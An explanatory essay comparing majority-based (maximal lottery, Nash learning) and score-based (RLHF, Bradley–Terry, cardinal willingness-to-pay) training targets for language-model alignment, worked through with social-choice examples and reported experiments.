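# Whether the response that wins majority comparisons is a good target for AI alignment

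## How pairwise comparisons become a training target

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work happens after a model has learned to predict text. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the ones people choose. Because people often disagree and a single model needs a single standard, any such method has to combine conflicting choices. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, deals with this problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that applies the theory to language models.

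Some methods train a model towards the behaviour that no alternative can beat in pairwise comparisons by human raters. This majority-based target depends only on how many people prefer one response to another, not how strongly they prefer it, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it a poor target. The standard training method uses the same comparisons differently.

### Counting choices

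A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Only that choice is recorded, so a rater who finds one response slightly clearer produces the same data as a rater who finds the other response offensive.

Combining the marks of many raters gives a win rate, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers response A to response B. The margin of A over B is the share of raters who prefer A minus the share who prefer B, so a margin of zero is a tie. If 60 per cent prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, then A has a win rate of 0.6 and a margin of 0.2. If an indifferent rater counts as half a vote for each side, the margin is twice the win rate minus one, so either number can be calculated from the other.

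*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours, which stand for three responses a model could give. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each cell in the table below gives the number of people who prefer the row's colour to the column's.

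| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. This makes blue the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others in a pairwise comparison. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on majority decisions in 1785. Red loses to blue but collects more votes in total, because all five people prefer it to green. Whether a model should answer blue or red depends on whether its training rewards winning every pairwise comparison or collecting the most votes.

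### Fitting a score to each response

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt, each with its own probability. A policy is the rule that assigns those probabilities, and training changes the policy. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a function that scores each response individually. They then adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. They usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the probabilities move away from those of the reference policy, the model before preference training.

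Fitting the scores requires some link between scores and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The sign ≻ means "is preferred by a random rater to". When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Chess ratings use the same formula. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable.

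Bradley–Terry treats raters as noisy observers of one shared scale, but each of the five raters is perfectly consistent, and they disagree with one another. No set of scores can reproduce their table, so the fit has to be a compromise. Blue has the same lead over red as over green, which would require equal scores for red and green, but every rater prefers red to green.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the responses in the comparison pool. The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a score for each response that can be adjusted independently. If the model predicted fewer wins for a response than raters gave it, raising that response's score would improve the fit, so at the best fit every response's predicted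 average win rate equals its observed one. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted average, ranking responses by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and observed win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives two points for a first place and one for a second when there are three candidates. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, as the last column of the table shows. These totals correspond to average win rates against the other two colours of 70, 60 and 20 per cent. RLHF therefore pushes a policy towards red. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for these five raters predict that about 58 per cent prefer red to blue, when in fact 40 per cent do. The fit reverses the result between red and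 blue because it has to match red's overall average, which is raised by red's five-to-nil win over green.

Green's effect on the Borda scores depends on how often it appears in the comparison pool. If green made up less than a fifth of the responses, and red and blue shared the rest equally, blue would have a higher Borda score than red, even though nobody's opinion had changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) makes this point more generally. A reward model scores one response at a time, so its score is an implicit comparison with the responses in its training data, and a different pool yields a different score.

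Reward models used in practice also don't meet the theorem's conditions. One neural network scores every response to every prompt, and it is trained on a sparse sample of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the scores must be a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one response above another even if every rater prefers the second. The Borda result describes only how the method handles disagreement among raters. Limited data and limited model flexibility add further errors.

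### Treating the comparisons as a game

The majority-based route does without scores. Imagine two players who each name a response to the same prompt, neither seeing the other's choice, after which a randomly drawn rater picks the response they prefer. Over many rounds a player's average gain is the margin of their response over the opponent's. One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game. The players may randomise, and a rule for randomising over responses is just what a policy is. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the win rate of policy π over policy π′, the chance that a rater prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The target is

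π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

The inner minimum finds, for a given policy, the opponent that does best against it. The outer maximum picks the policy with the highest win rate against its worst opponent. With the five raters, a policy that always answers green never wins against red. A policy that always answers red wins 40 per cent of the time against blue. A policy that always answers blue wins 60 per cent of the time against either of the other colours, so its worst opponent is another policy that always answers blue, which it ties. Any mixture of colours wins less than half the time against blue. The majority-based target is therefore blue, whereas RLHF leans towards red.

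If the list of responses is finite, a solution exists whatever the raters prefer. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Under this theorem, when players may randomise, the best average result one player can guarantee equals the lowest result the other can hold them to. In the comparison game, both players choose from the same responses under the same rules, so their guaranteed win rates must be equal. Since the two rates add up to one, each is one half. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use this argument to show that some policy beats or ties every other policy on average. Despite the word "winner", this policy may only break even against a good opponent, and it can lose a particular comparison with a particular rater.

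If there is a Condorcet winner, the unique solution is to give that response every time. As with blue, any policy that sometimes gives a different response loses, on average, to one that always gives the winner.

There may be no response that wins a majority against every other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also consider three raters, Ana, Bob and Carla. Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green. Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a Condorcet cycle. The colours have equal Borda scores, since each wins half of its comparisons, and a policy that always chooses the same colour loses two to one to some other colour.

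The solution of the game is to give each colour with probability one third. Against any opposing colour, this mixture ties a third of the time, wins a majority a third of the time, and loses by the same margin a third of the time, so it breaks even on average. Any other mixture can be beaten. For example, a policy that answers red half the time, and blue and green a quarter of the time each, loses on average to one that always answers green.

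The responses in a cycle need not receive equal probabilities. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose red beats blue by 55 per cent to 45, blue beats green by 65 to 35, and green beats red by 60 to 40. The margins are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so red gets a probability of one half, blue one third and green one sixth. The sizes of the majorities therefore matter in a cycle, but they don't matter when there is a Condorcet winner, because a response that beats every rival receives all the probability whether it wins 51 per cent or 99 per cent of each comparison.

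Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn arrived at it independently in 1984, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). A lottery is a probability distribution over the candidates, and it is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is non-negative. Kreweras counted only the direction of each majority, which would give each candidate in the unequal cycle above a probability of one third. Fishburn also covered the version that uses the size of the margin, which is the version at issue in alignment.

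Researchers in other fields found the same object and gave it other names. Dudík and colleagues, who were studying systems such as search engines that learn from users' choices between alternatives, called it the von Neumann winner. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, took it as the goal for reinforcement learning when no reward function can explain the preferences. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it the minimax winner. It appeals to theorists partly because two consistency conditions single it out among randomised voting rules. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend this result to the standard setting with a finite number of voters.

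### From the game to a language model

Linear programming solves the game exactly when the list of candidates is short. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the margin table. A language model can produce far more responses than any table could hold, so developers have to approximate the solution by training.

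In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the win rate of one over the other. A preference model doesn't have to rank all responses on a single scale, so it can represent a cycle. It is also much less sensitive than a reward model to the pool of responses behind the training data, because it takes both responses as input. NLHF then trains the policy towards the Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

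Swamy and colleagues do this by self-play. Their algorithm draws several responses from the current policy, uses the preference model to compare them, and rewards each response by its share of wins. Because the game is symmetric, a single policy can serve as its own opponent. The reward resembles a Borda score, but the competing responses come from the model itself and change as it trains. With the five raters, red would lead at first, while green was still common. As green became rare, red would win less often and blue would overtake it. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the successive policies approaches the solution of the game. Developers usually add a KL penalty here too, which keeps the result closer to the reference policy.

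Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the NLHF target without this penalty is the maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random. They also trained small models on the colour examples, starting from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. They used a single prompt, a request for the model's favourite colour, and sampled 2,048 comparisons for each population. On the preferences of the five raters, the RLHF model learned to answer red and the self-play model learned to answer blue, each with probability close to one. On the three-way cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF model answered only green, although nothing in the raters' preferences favours green.

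These runs confirm the arithmetic under easy conditions that open-ended text does not offer. There were only three possible answers, and the self-play model received win rates counted directly from the dataset, whereas a realistic pipeline would need a learned preference model. The experimenters also filled a tenth of each self-play batch with a uniform sample of the three colours, so no colour could drop out of the comparison early.

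### What the count keeps and what it discards

A majority-based target records how many people are on each side of every comparison but not how much each of them cares. The five raters can show how much this omission can matter. We can put each person's valuation of a colour on a common scale from 0 to 1 and call the mean over all raters the colour's average utility.

Suppose first that the three people who prefer blue value it at 1, red at 0.95 and green at 0, while the other two value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. Red then has an average utility of 0.97 and blue has 0.6. Now suppose the three value blue at 1, red at 0.1 and green at 0, while the two value red at 1, green at 0.95 and blue at 0.9. Blue's average is now 0.96 and red's is 0.46. All five people rank the colors the same way in both cases, so the win rates don't change and the majority-based target is blue both times,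 even though blue is a fairly bad answer in the first case and a very good one in the second.

RLHF favors red in both cases. Its reward comes from the same counts, so it doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer a response, even though it is a number on a continuous scale. Replacing a maximal lottery with a Borda score changes how the votes are combined but does not recover the lost valuations. Wang and colleagues observe that preferences can always be reconstructed from rewards, and the two cases above show why the reverse is not true. The example assumes that raters always choose the response they value more. If they are less consistent when two responses are close in value, the win rates retain some information about intensity, and theorists can then bound the worst-case loss of average utility, which they call distortion.

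Pooled win rates also don't show whether the same people repeatedly end up on the losing side, and a comparison can't show whether both responses were poor.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments keep only the majority's verdict on each pair and treat the dissenting votes as noise. A three-to-two split then enters the data exactly as a five-to-nil split does. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. (Swamy and colleagues instead use "Copeland winner" for the response with the largest sum of margins, which is the Borda winner.) Among the five raters' colours, blue wins two contests, red one and green none. The same reward-fitting procedure that put red first on the full counts therefore puts blue first on the majority labels, which contain less information about what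 the five people think.

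## The case for the response that wins comparisons

Whether a model trained on the five raters answers red or blue depends on how often green appears in the comparisons and on whether developers keep the dissenting votes. These seemingly technical settings decide whose preference prevails, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues want developers to make that decision openly. A trained model turns a population's preferences into a probability for each response, so it already works as a randomised voting rule, whether or not anyone designed it as one. They propose first choosing a rule for its properties, in their case the maximal lottery, and then training the model to imitate it.

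### The argument from disagreement

Defenders first argue that one reward function cannot represent people who disagree. The clearest case is a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red, because no set of scores can match all three preferences. Swamy and colleagues doubt that pooled choices will avoid such cycles, even if each rater is consistent. For elections, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. But elections have few candidates. In simulations with 15 voters and a common model of political opinion, a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three candidates and 59 per cent of the time with 50, and a language model chooses among far more responses than that.

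When a cycle does occur, a fitted score still has to rank the responses in some order, and training then exaggerates small differences in score. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of nearly equal size, each of which cares about only one comparison. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, A gets the highest score and RLHF without a KL penalty produces A every time. If the first group is slightly larger, it produces B every time. In both cases, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability close to one third.

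This stability depends on the cycle. Swamy and colleagues also describe a case where raters split evenly between two options, and a small error in the reward model leads RLHF to give one option almost exclusively. The maximal lottery does no better in this case, because it allows any mixture of the two at an exact tie, and a single extra vote for either option gives that option all the probability.

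When one reward function explains the raters' choices, defenders see no harm in switching to a majority-based target, because the policy with the highest reward also wins the comparisons. Munos and colleagues point out that the two targets can favour different policies even if the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, when training cannot produce a policy that gives the best response every time. Suppose one available policy always gives answers that score 1, while another gives an answer that scores 8 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 1.25, but raters prefer the first policy's answer in about 66 per cent of comparisons, so a majority-based target picks the first. Which policy is better depends on whether a score of 8 means that people gain a great deal or only that the answer nearly always wins.

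The defenders also hold that a result is illegitimate if a majority would vote to replace it. If the model answers red, three of the five raters would replace red with blue, and the developer's only defence would be that red did better against green than blue did, when green is nobody's first choice. No majority would vote to replace blue. In the three-way cycle, a majority would replace any single colour, and only the even mixture avoids this. But it does so only before the draw. Once the model has drawn red, Bob and Carla would still rather have green. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* concedes that a lottery would be a highly controversial way to choose a president, and recommends lotteries for small, recurring decisions, such as which song an internet radio station plays next. A chatbot that answers similar requests from many people is closer to the radio station, although some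 of those requests matter more than the choice of a song.

The remaining argument is that a maximal lottery needs only comparisons, which are usually all that developers collect. RLHF also needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Wang and colleagues proved that comparisons may not identify the policy with the highest reward if this link is unknown, even when only two links are possible. The same is true if raters always choose the response they value more, because developers then cannot tell from the data whether a model should reliably give a middling response or gamble between a better one and a worse one. This is a good reason to distrust the size of a fitted reward, but a weaker reason to rely only on comparisons, because developers could ask raters for more information. Maura-Rivero and colleagues themselves ask whether there are better ways to learn what people prefer than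 showing them pairs of sentences.

### The formal properties

A rule is majority-consistent if it selects the response that more than half of the raters rank first whenever there is one. Condorcet-consistency is stronger, because a Condorcet winner can be the first choice of only a few raters. If two raters rank red, green, blue, two rank blue, green, red, and a fifth ranks green first, green beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. The maximal lottery has both properties, and the Borda rule has neither, as its choice of red for the original five raters shows.

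When every possible text is a candidate, there may rarely be a response that beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that there is always a Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats everything outside the group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might be a collection of good summaries, any of which they would accept. But membership in the Smith set is a weak guarantee. If three raters rank four summaries in the orders ABCD, BCDA and CDAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so all four are in the set, even though every rater prefers C to D. The maximal lottery does better than the reply requires, because it gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and never chooses D.

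Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that a choice between two options not depend on a third. When the five raters compare only red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two under both the Borda rule and the maximal lottery. Adding green doesn't change how any rater ranks red against blue, but it makes red the Borda winner, while blue still wins under the maximal lottery.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic rule for ranking three or more options can have this independence, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2020) uses lotteries as the outcomes and drops the requirement that a group which prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Under the paper's assumptions, exactly one rule satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats all voters alike. That rule ranks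 one lottery above another when its expected margin over the other is positive, and the maximal lottery is the one that no other lottery beats.

The independence in this theorem applies to the comparison between two lotteries, so adding a third option can still change the probabilities a model ends up with. If Ana, Bob and Carla choose between red and blue, two of them prefer red and the maximal lottery always picks red. Adding green creates the cycle and cuts red's probability to one third. A defender can fairly answer that green is relevant here because it beats red.

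Machine-learning researchers also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different property, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues distinguish from Arrow's. It requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same when a third option is added. If people are evenly split between "cat" and "dog" and someone adds "feline", keeping the ratios equal would reduce the probability of "dog" from one half to one third, although nobody's preference between the two animals has changed.

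Invariance to clones handles such cases. Voting theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Green is a clone of red, since all five raters place it immediately below red. If green were a clumsy paraphrase of red, adding it would have moved an RLHF model from blue to red. Adding a clone doesn't change the probabilities that a maximal lottery gives the other responses. If someone added crimson, a clone of red, to the three-way cycle, blue and green would keep a third each, and red and crimson would share the remaining third. A stricter condition, composition-consistency, also requires red and crimson to split that third as the rule would if they were the only options, so red would keep all of it if two of the three raters preferred it to crimson.

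Population-consistency requires that if two groups of raters separately arrive at the same lottery, the combined group must accept it too. Swamy and colleagues think this matters for developers who reuse old preference datasets. Maximal lotteries have this property because pooling the votes adds the two groups' margins. If a lottery's expected margin against every rival is non-negative in both groups, it is also non-negative in the combined group.

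A rule that cannot randomise has to give up either this property or Condorcet-consistency, as an example with nine raters shows. In the first group of three, two people rank red, green, blue and one ranks green, blue, red, so the majority chooses red. The second group has two people with each of Ana's, Bob's and Carla's rankings. A deterministic rule declares a three-way tie there because it has no basis for separating the colours. Red is then acceptable to both groups, and the property requires it to be acceptable to all nine people. But green beats each of the other colours by five votes to four in the combined group, so Condorcet-consistency requires green alone. The maximal lottery avoids the contradiction because it picks red for the first group and an even mixture of the colours for the second, which leaves the groups with no answer in common.

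Among randomised rules, only the maximal lottery satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. In their 2026 paper, Brandl and Brandt show that dropping either condition lets in other rules. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and follows that person's first choice, is population-consistent but violates composition-consistency. For the five raters, it would answer blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent. Another rule, which cubes every margin before solving the game, handles clones correctly but fails when groups merge. The uniqueness proof assumes an unlimited supply of possible options, and with a finite supply the result holds only approximately.

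The exact maximal lottery has these properties, but a KL penalty moves the policy away from it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship in which people are weighted by how much text they have written. They object that the penalty leaves RLHF halfway between the pretrained model and the Borda winner. The same objection applies to NLHF with a KL penalty.

### The colour experiments

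Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the effect of green by training the same small Gemma model on a second dataset, in which the five raters compared only red and blue. Both RLHF and self-play produced a model that almost always answered blue. Only the RLHF model had answered red when the data included green, so the reversal that the Borda count predicts occurs in a trained language model. Green loses to both red and blue, so the test does not cover the harder case in which a new option creates a cycle.

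The set-up was very artificial. The prompt supplied the beginning of the answer, leaving the model to add a colour, and during self-play any word outside the dataset automatically lost to a colour in it. Neither method used a KL penalty. The self-play policy trained for 30 epochs and the RLHF policy for four, with different learning rates and batch sizes. Only self-play included a bonus for varied answers.

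That bonus for variety pushes the model towards an even split in the three-way cycle, and so does the uniform sample of colours in each batch. The maximal lottery for this cycle is also an even split, so the self-play result is weak evidence that the method can find the right mixture. A cycle with unequal margins would have been a better test, because its maximal lottery would be uneven.

### Near-duplicates

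The strongest technical objection concerns paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model tends to express one answer in many forms, reordering the explanation or using more or fewer words. Raters may slightly prefer some versions to others, so the versions are not exact clones. Even an arbitrarily close near-duplicate can change the maximal lottery.

Suppose 51 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, so the model always gives A. Someone then adds A′, a paraphrase of A that appeals to slightly different people. A′ beats A by 51 to 49 but loses to B by 51 to 49. The three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, so the probability that the model gives B rises from zero to one third. This requires only two of the 100 raters to rank B between A and A′. With a closer paraphrase, the raters must be more evenly divided between A and B for this to happen, but however close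 the paraphrase is, it can still happen if the division is even enough.

If A beat B by 60 to 40, a close paraphrase of A would beat B too, and only the split between the two wordings would be in doubt. The problem therefore arises only on questions that divide raters almost evenly. Even then, the change loses few votes, because B was only two votes behind. But users would get B, a substantively different answer, a third of the time because someone had reworded A.

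Standard reward models have a broader version of this problem. Adding paraphrases of green to the comparison pool has the same effect as making green more common, which can move the Borda winner from blue to red even though blue beats red by a clear margin. But Halpern and colleagues describe a repair for reward models that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases lie close together and divide one region's weight among them, so adding another barely affects the other scores. The repair provably works if win rates change smoothly between similar responses, but developers have to decide how to measure similarity. The maximal lottery has no such guarantee. Developers could merge paraphrases before running the game, but they would again have to decide which responses count as the same.

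### Consistency and benefit

Arrow's conditions lead to the maximal lottery partly because the theorem leaves out strength of preference. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, a person's ranking of the options determines which lotteries that person prefers. Suppose a rater values blue at 1, red at 0.95 and green at 0, and can have either red for certain or a lottery that gives blue 60 per cent of the time and green 40 per cent. Someone who cared about average value would take red. Under the theorem's assumption, the rater prefers the lottery, because it will probably produce a colour they rank above red. Brandl and Brandt also found that if people do judge lotteries by average value, no rule that treats everyone alike can satisfy Arrow's conditions unless each person only divides the options into two classes, good and bad. The rule that then satisfies the conditions is approval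 voting, which counts how many people put each option in the good class.

The two consistency conditions also do not establish that a rule serves people well. Brandl and Brandt's 2026 paper includes a rule that reverses every voter's ranking and then returns the maximal lottery. This rule is both population-consistent and composition-consistent, but for the five raters it would always choose green, the colour that loses to both of the others. Condorcet-consistency would exclude this rule, but only by requiring majority rule from the start. The uniqueness theorem excludes it with a much weaker condition: with one voter and two options, the rule must not always choose the option the voter likes less. This is the only one of the theorem's basic conditions that depends on what the rankings mean, and it ignores how much the voter gains or loses.

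## The case for measuring how strongly people prefer a response

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models that differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer. Model B repeats the error, but its answers to the other two prompts have better spelling and a little more style. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 to the developer and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, Model A is much better.

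Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. Ordinal feedback records which response is better, while cardinal feedback also records by how much. They proved that no training method using only ordinal feedback about individual prompts can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better poem when asked for one. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers the second. Both would mark every comparison the same way, so their datasets would be identical however many comparisons they made. A method given identical data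 has to return the same model, which would be the wrong choice for one of the developers.

This matters only when training forces a trade-off. A model that gave the best answer to both prompts would suit both developers, and comparisons would be enough to find it. In practice, the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, and the same weights have to serve every prompt, so improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher error than they started with.

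RLHF and DPO still have this problem, even though they use the Bradley–Terry model to infer the size of a preference from how reliably raters choose one response over another. Raters will almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and they will almost always prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as about equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how reliably raters would make the same choice.

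### From one developer to many raters

Whitfill and Slocum state that their theorem concerns one developer's preferences, not disagreement between people. It still applies to majority-based targets, because these must handle many prompts at once. Halpern and colleagues define the NLHF target by a win rate averaged over prompts. If the policy can choose its answer to each prompt independently, the averaging is harmless, since a policy that wins on every prompt also wins on average. When training forces a trade-off between prompts, a win on one counts as much as a win on any other, and a prompt gets more weight only if it occurs more often.

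In the medical example, Model B would have an average win rate of two thirds even if every rater preferred Model A overall, because nobody asked the raters to compare the models as wholes. This undercuts the argument that a result is illegitimate if a majority would vote to replace it, since every rater would vote to replace the model that the win rate favours.

A developer could partly correct for this by making medical prompts more common in training. But that would raise the weight of every comparison on those prompts, including comparisons between two safe answers that differ only by a comma.

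The theorem covers only data in which each comparison stays within one prompt, so it doesn't show that raters have to provide numbers. A rater could also say which of two improvements matters more, and the two developers in the proof would answer differently. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength is enough to determine how much a person values each response, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Whitfill and Slocum point out that comparing entire models could take a rater weeks, but comparing small bundles of prompts would be manageable. A majority vote on bundles would take account of how each rater weighs the prompts against one another, but not of whether one rater cares more than another.

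That omission causes a similar failure when different people's comparisons are pooled. Suppose a third of raters value A above B by 4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, while the rest value B above A by 1.2 points. A wins about 48 per cent of comparisons, although its average value is about half a point higher. A would win about the same share if every rater valued B above A by 0.07 points, so the win rate alone can't be used to tell which response has the higher average value. Halpern and colleagues explain that this can happen even with one prompt and two responses, unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its lead in value.

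### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference by asking raters for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists have long used this question to value goods without a market price. An ordinary five-point rating would not work, because a response rated 5 is not necessarily five times as good as a response rated 1. If each dollar represents the same amount of value, a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements, so a developer can add up gains and losses across prompts.

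Five raters judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. They reported that stating an amount made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer. In one pair given a high value, one response explained common data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair given a low value, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family".

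The researchers then modified DPO so that the difference between two responses' implied rewards had to match the stated payment. In their first experiment, the available models were mixtures of two models that differed on only three prompts, so raters could also say which of the two they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the cardinal method gave more weight to the preferred model 90.27 per cent of the time, compared with 83.29 per cent for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67 and 33.33 per cent. Either choice counted as correct when the rater was indifferent, so these percentages work out to 32 trials where only the cardinal method was right, four where only DPO was right, and 12 ties.

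This experiment is the most relevant to majority-based targets, although it did not include a Nash method. If the two models each give one fixed answer per prompt, DPO favours whichever model wins on more of the three prompts, as would a Nash method given the same choices. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that gave promising results.

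A second experiment replaced the raters with a reward model whose scores the researchers treated as the truth. The cardinal method's average score was 50 per cent higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. But DPO used only which response in each pair scored higher, while the cardinal method used the exact difference in scores, and people cannot report their preferences that precisely.

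The third experiment used the real payments to train Mistral-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. The table gives the main results in per cent. The first four rows show how often each trained model ranked the rater's preferred response above the other one. The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether an improvement was in substance or style. Arena-Hard is a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

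| | DPO | Cardinal method |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Improvements in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The results fit the theory, in that the cardinal method got about as many pairs right as DPO but did better on the pairs raters considered important and worse on style. But the evidence is weak, because both models were close to chance on the full set of pairs, both lost to GPT-4 more than 94 per cent of the time, and Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for these results. The gap between the two methods also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. When the penalty was a tenth as large, the cardinal method ranked 65 per cent of pairs correctly and DPO 50 per cent. When it was 2.5 times as large, both fell to 34 per cent, well below chance.

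The full training runs use DPO, which is a poor substitute for a majority-based method because it relies on the Bradley–Terry model. The runs suggest that information about preference intensity can improve DPO on a small model, but they don't show how much it would improve a Nash method, or a much larger model that makes fewer trade-offs.

### Comparing one person's scale with another's

A single developer only has to use their own scale consistently. A method that adds up many raters' payments must also assume that a dollar means the same to each of them. A rich rater might offer five dollars for an improvement that a poorer rater values more but would offer less for. Adding up the raw amounts would give the richer rater more influence over the model.

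Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each rater's payments by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the payments vary. This removes the effect of income differences, but also real differences in how much people care. If one rater finds most answers equally acceptable and another depends on the answers for medical decisions, their payments will have the same spread after the adjustment. Rating scales have the same problem, because one person's 90 may reflect no more enthusiasm than another's 70.

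Defenders of majority-based targets can reasonably say that counting votes avoids guessing how strongly people prefer a response, but it still involves a judgment about whose loss matters more, because it lets three people's small gains outweigh two people's large losses. A developer may have good reasons to give everyone an equal vote, such as wanting a rule that people can accept without agreeing on how to measure their interests. Those reasons concern fairness and don't show that the majority's choice does more good.

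*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers, who traced Arrow's theorem to the assumption that utilities are purely ordinal and cannot be compared between people. If utilities are comparable enough, it becomes possible to choose the response with the highest average utility. The formal case for maximal lotteries is therefore strongest if such comparisons are meaningless, and weaker if even rough ones are possible.

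The payments in the dataset were also hypothetical. Raters earned about 15 dollars an hour whatever amounts they entered, so overstating a value cost them nothing, and a rater who wanted more influence could exaggerate on purpose. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to support their view that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. Their bonus scheme also rewarded raters for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to predict a typical answer when their own view was unusual. A separate check found about 67 per cent agreement between raters, but each pair in the training data had only one rater, so nobody can use that data to measure how far people differ on the same pair.

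### When the answers are unstable

Both sides assume that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't. The researchers searched two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale for cases where one person had rated the same or similar content more than once. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered help. Another rated two requests that meant much the same, both for help with manipulating a nuclear reactor while disabling its safety systems, and gave one the maximum harm rating of 100 and the other 0.

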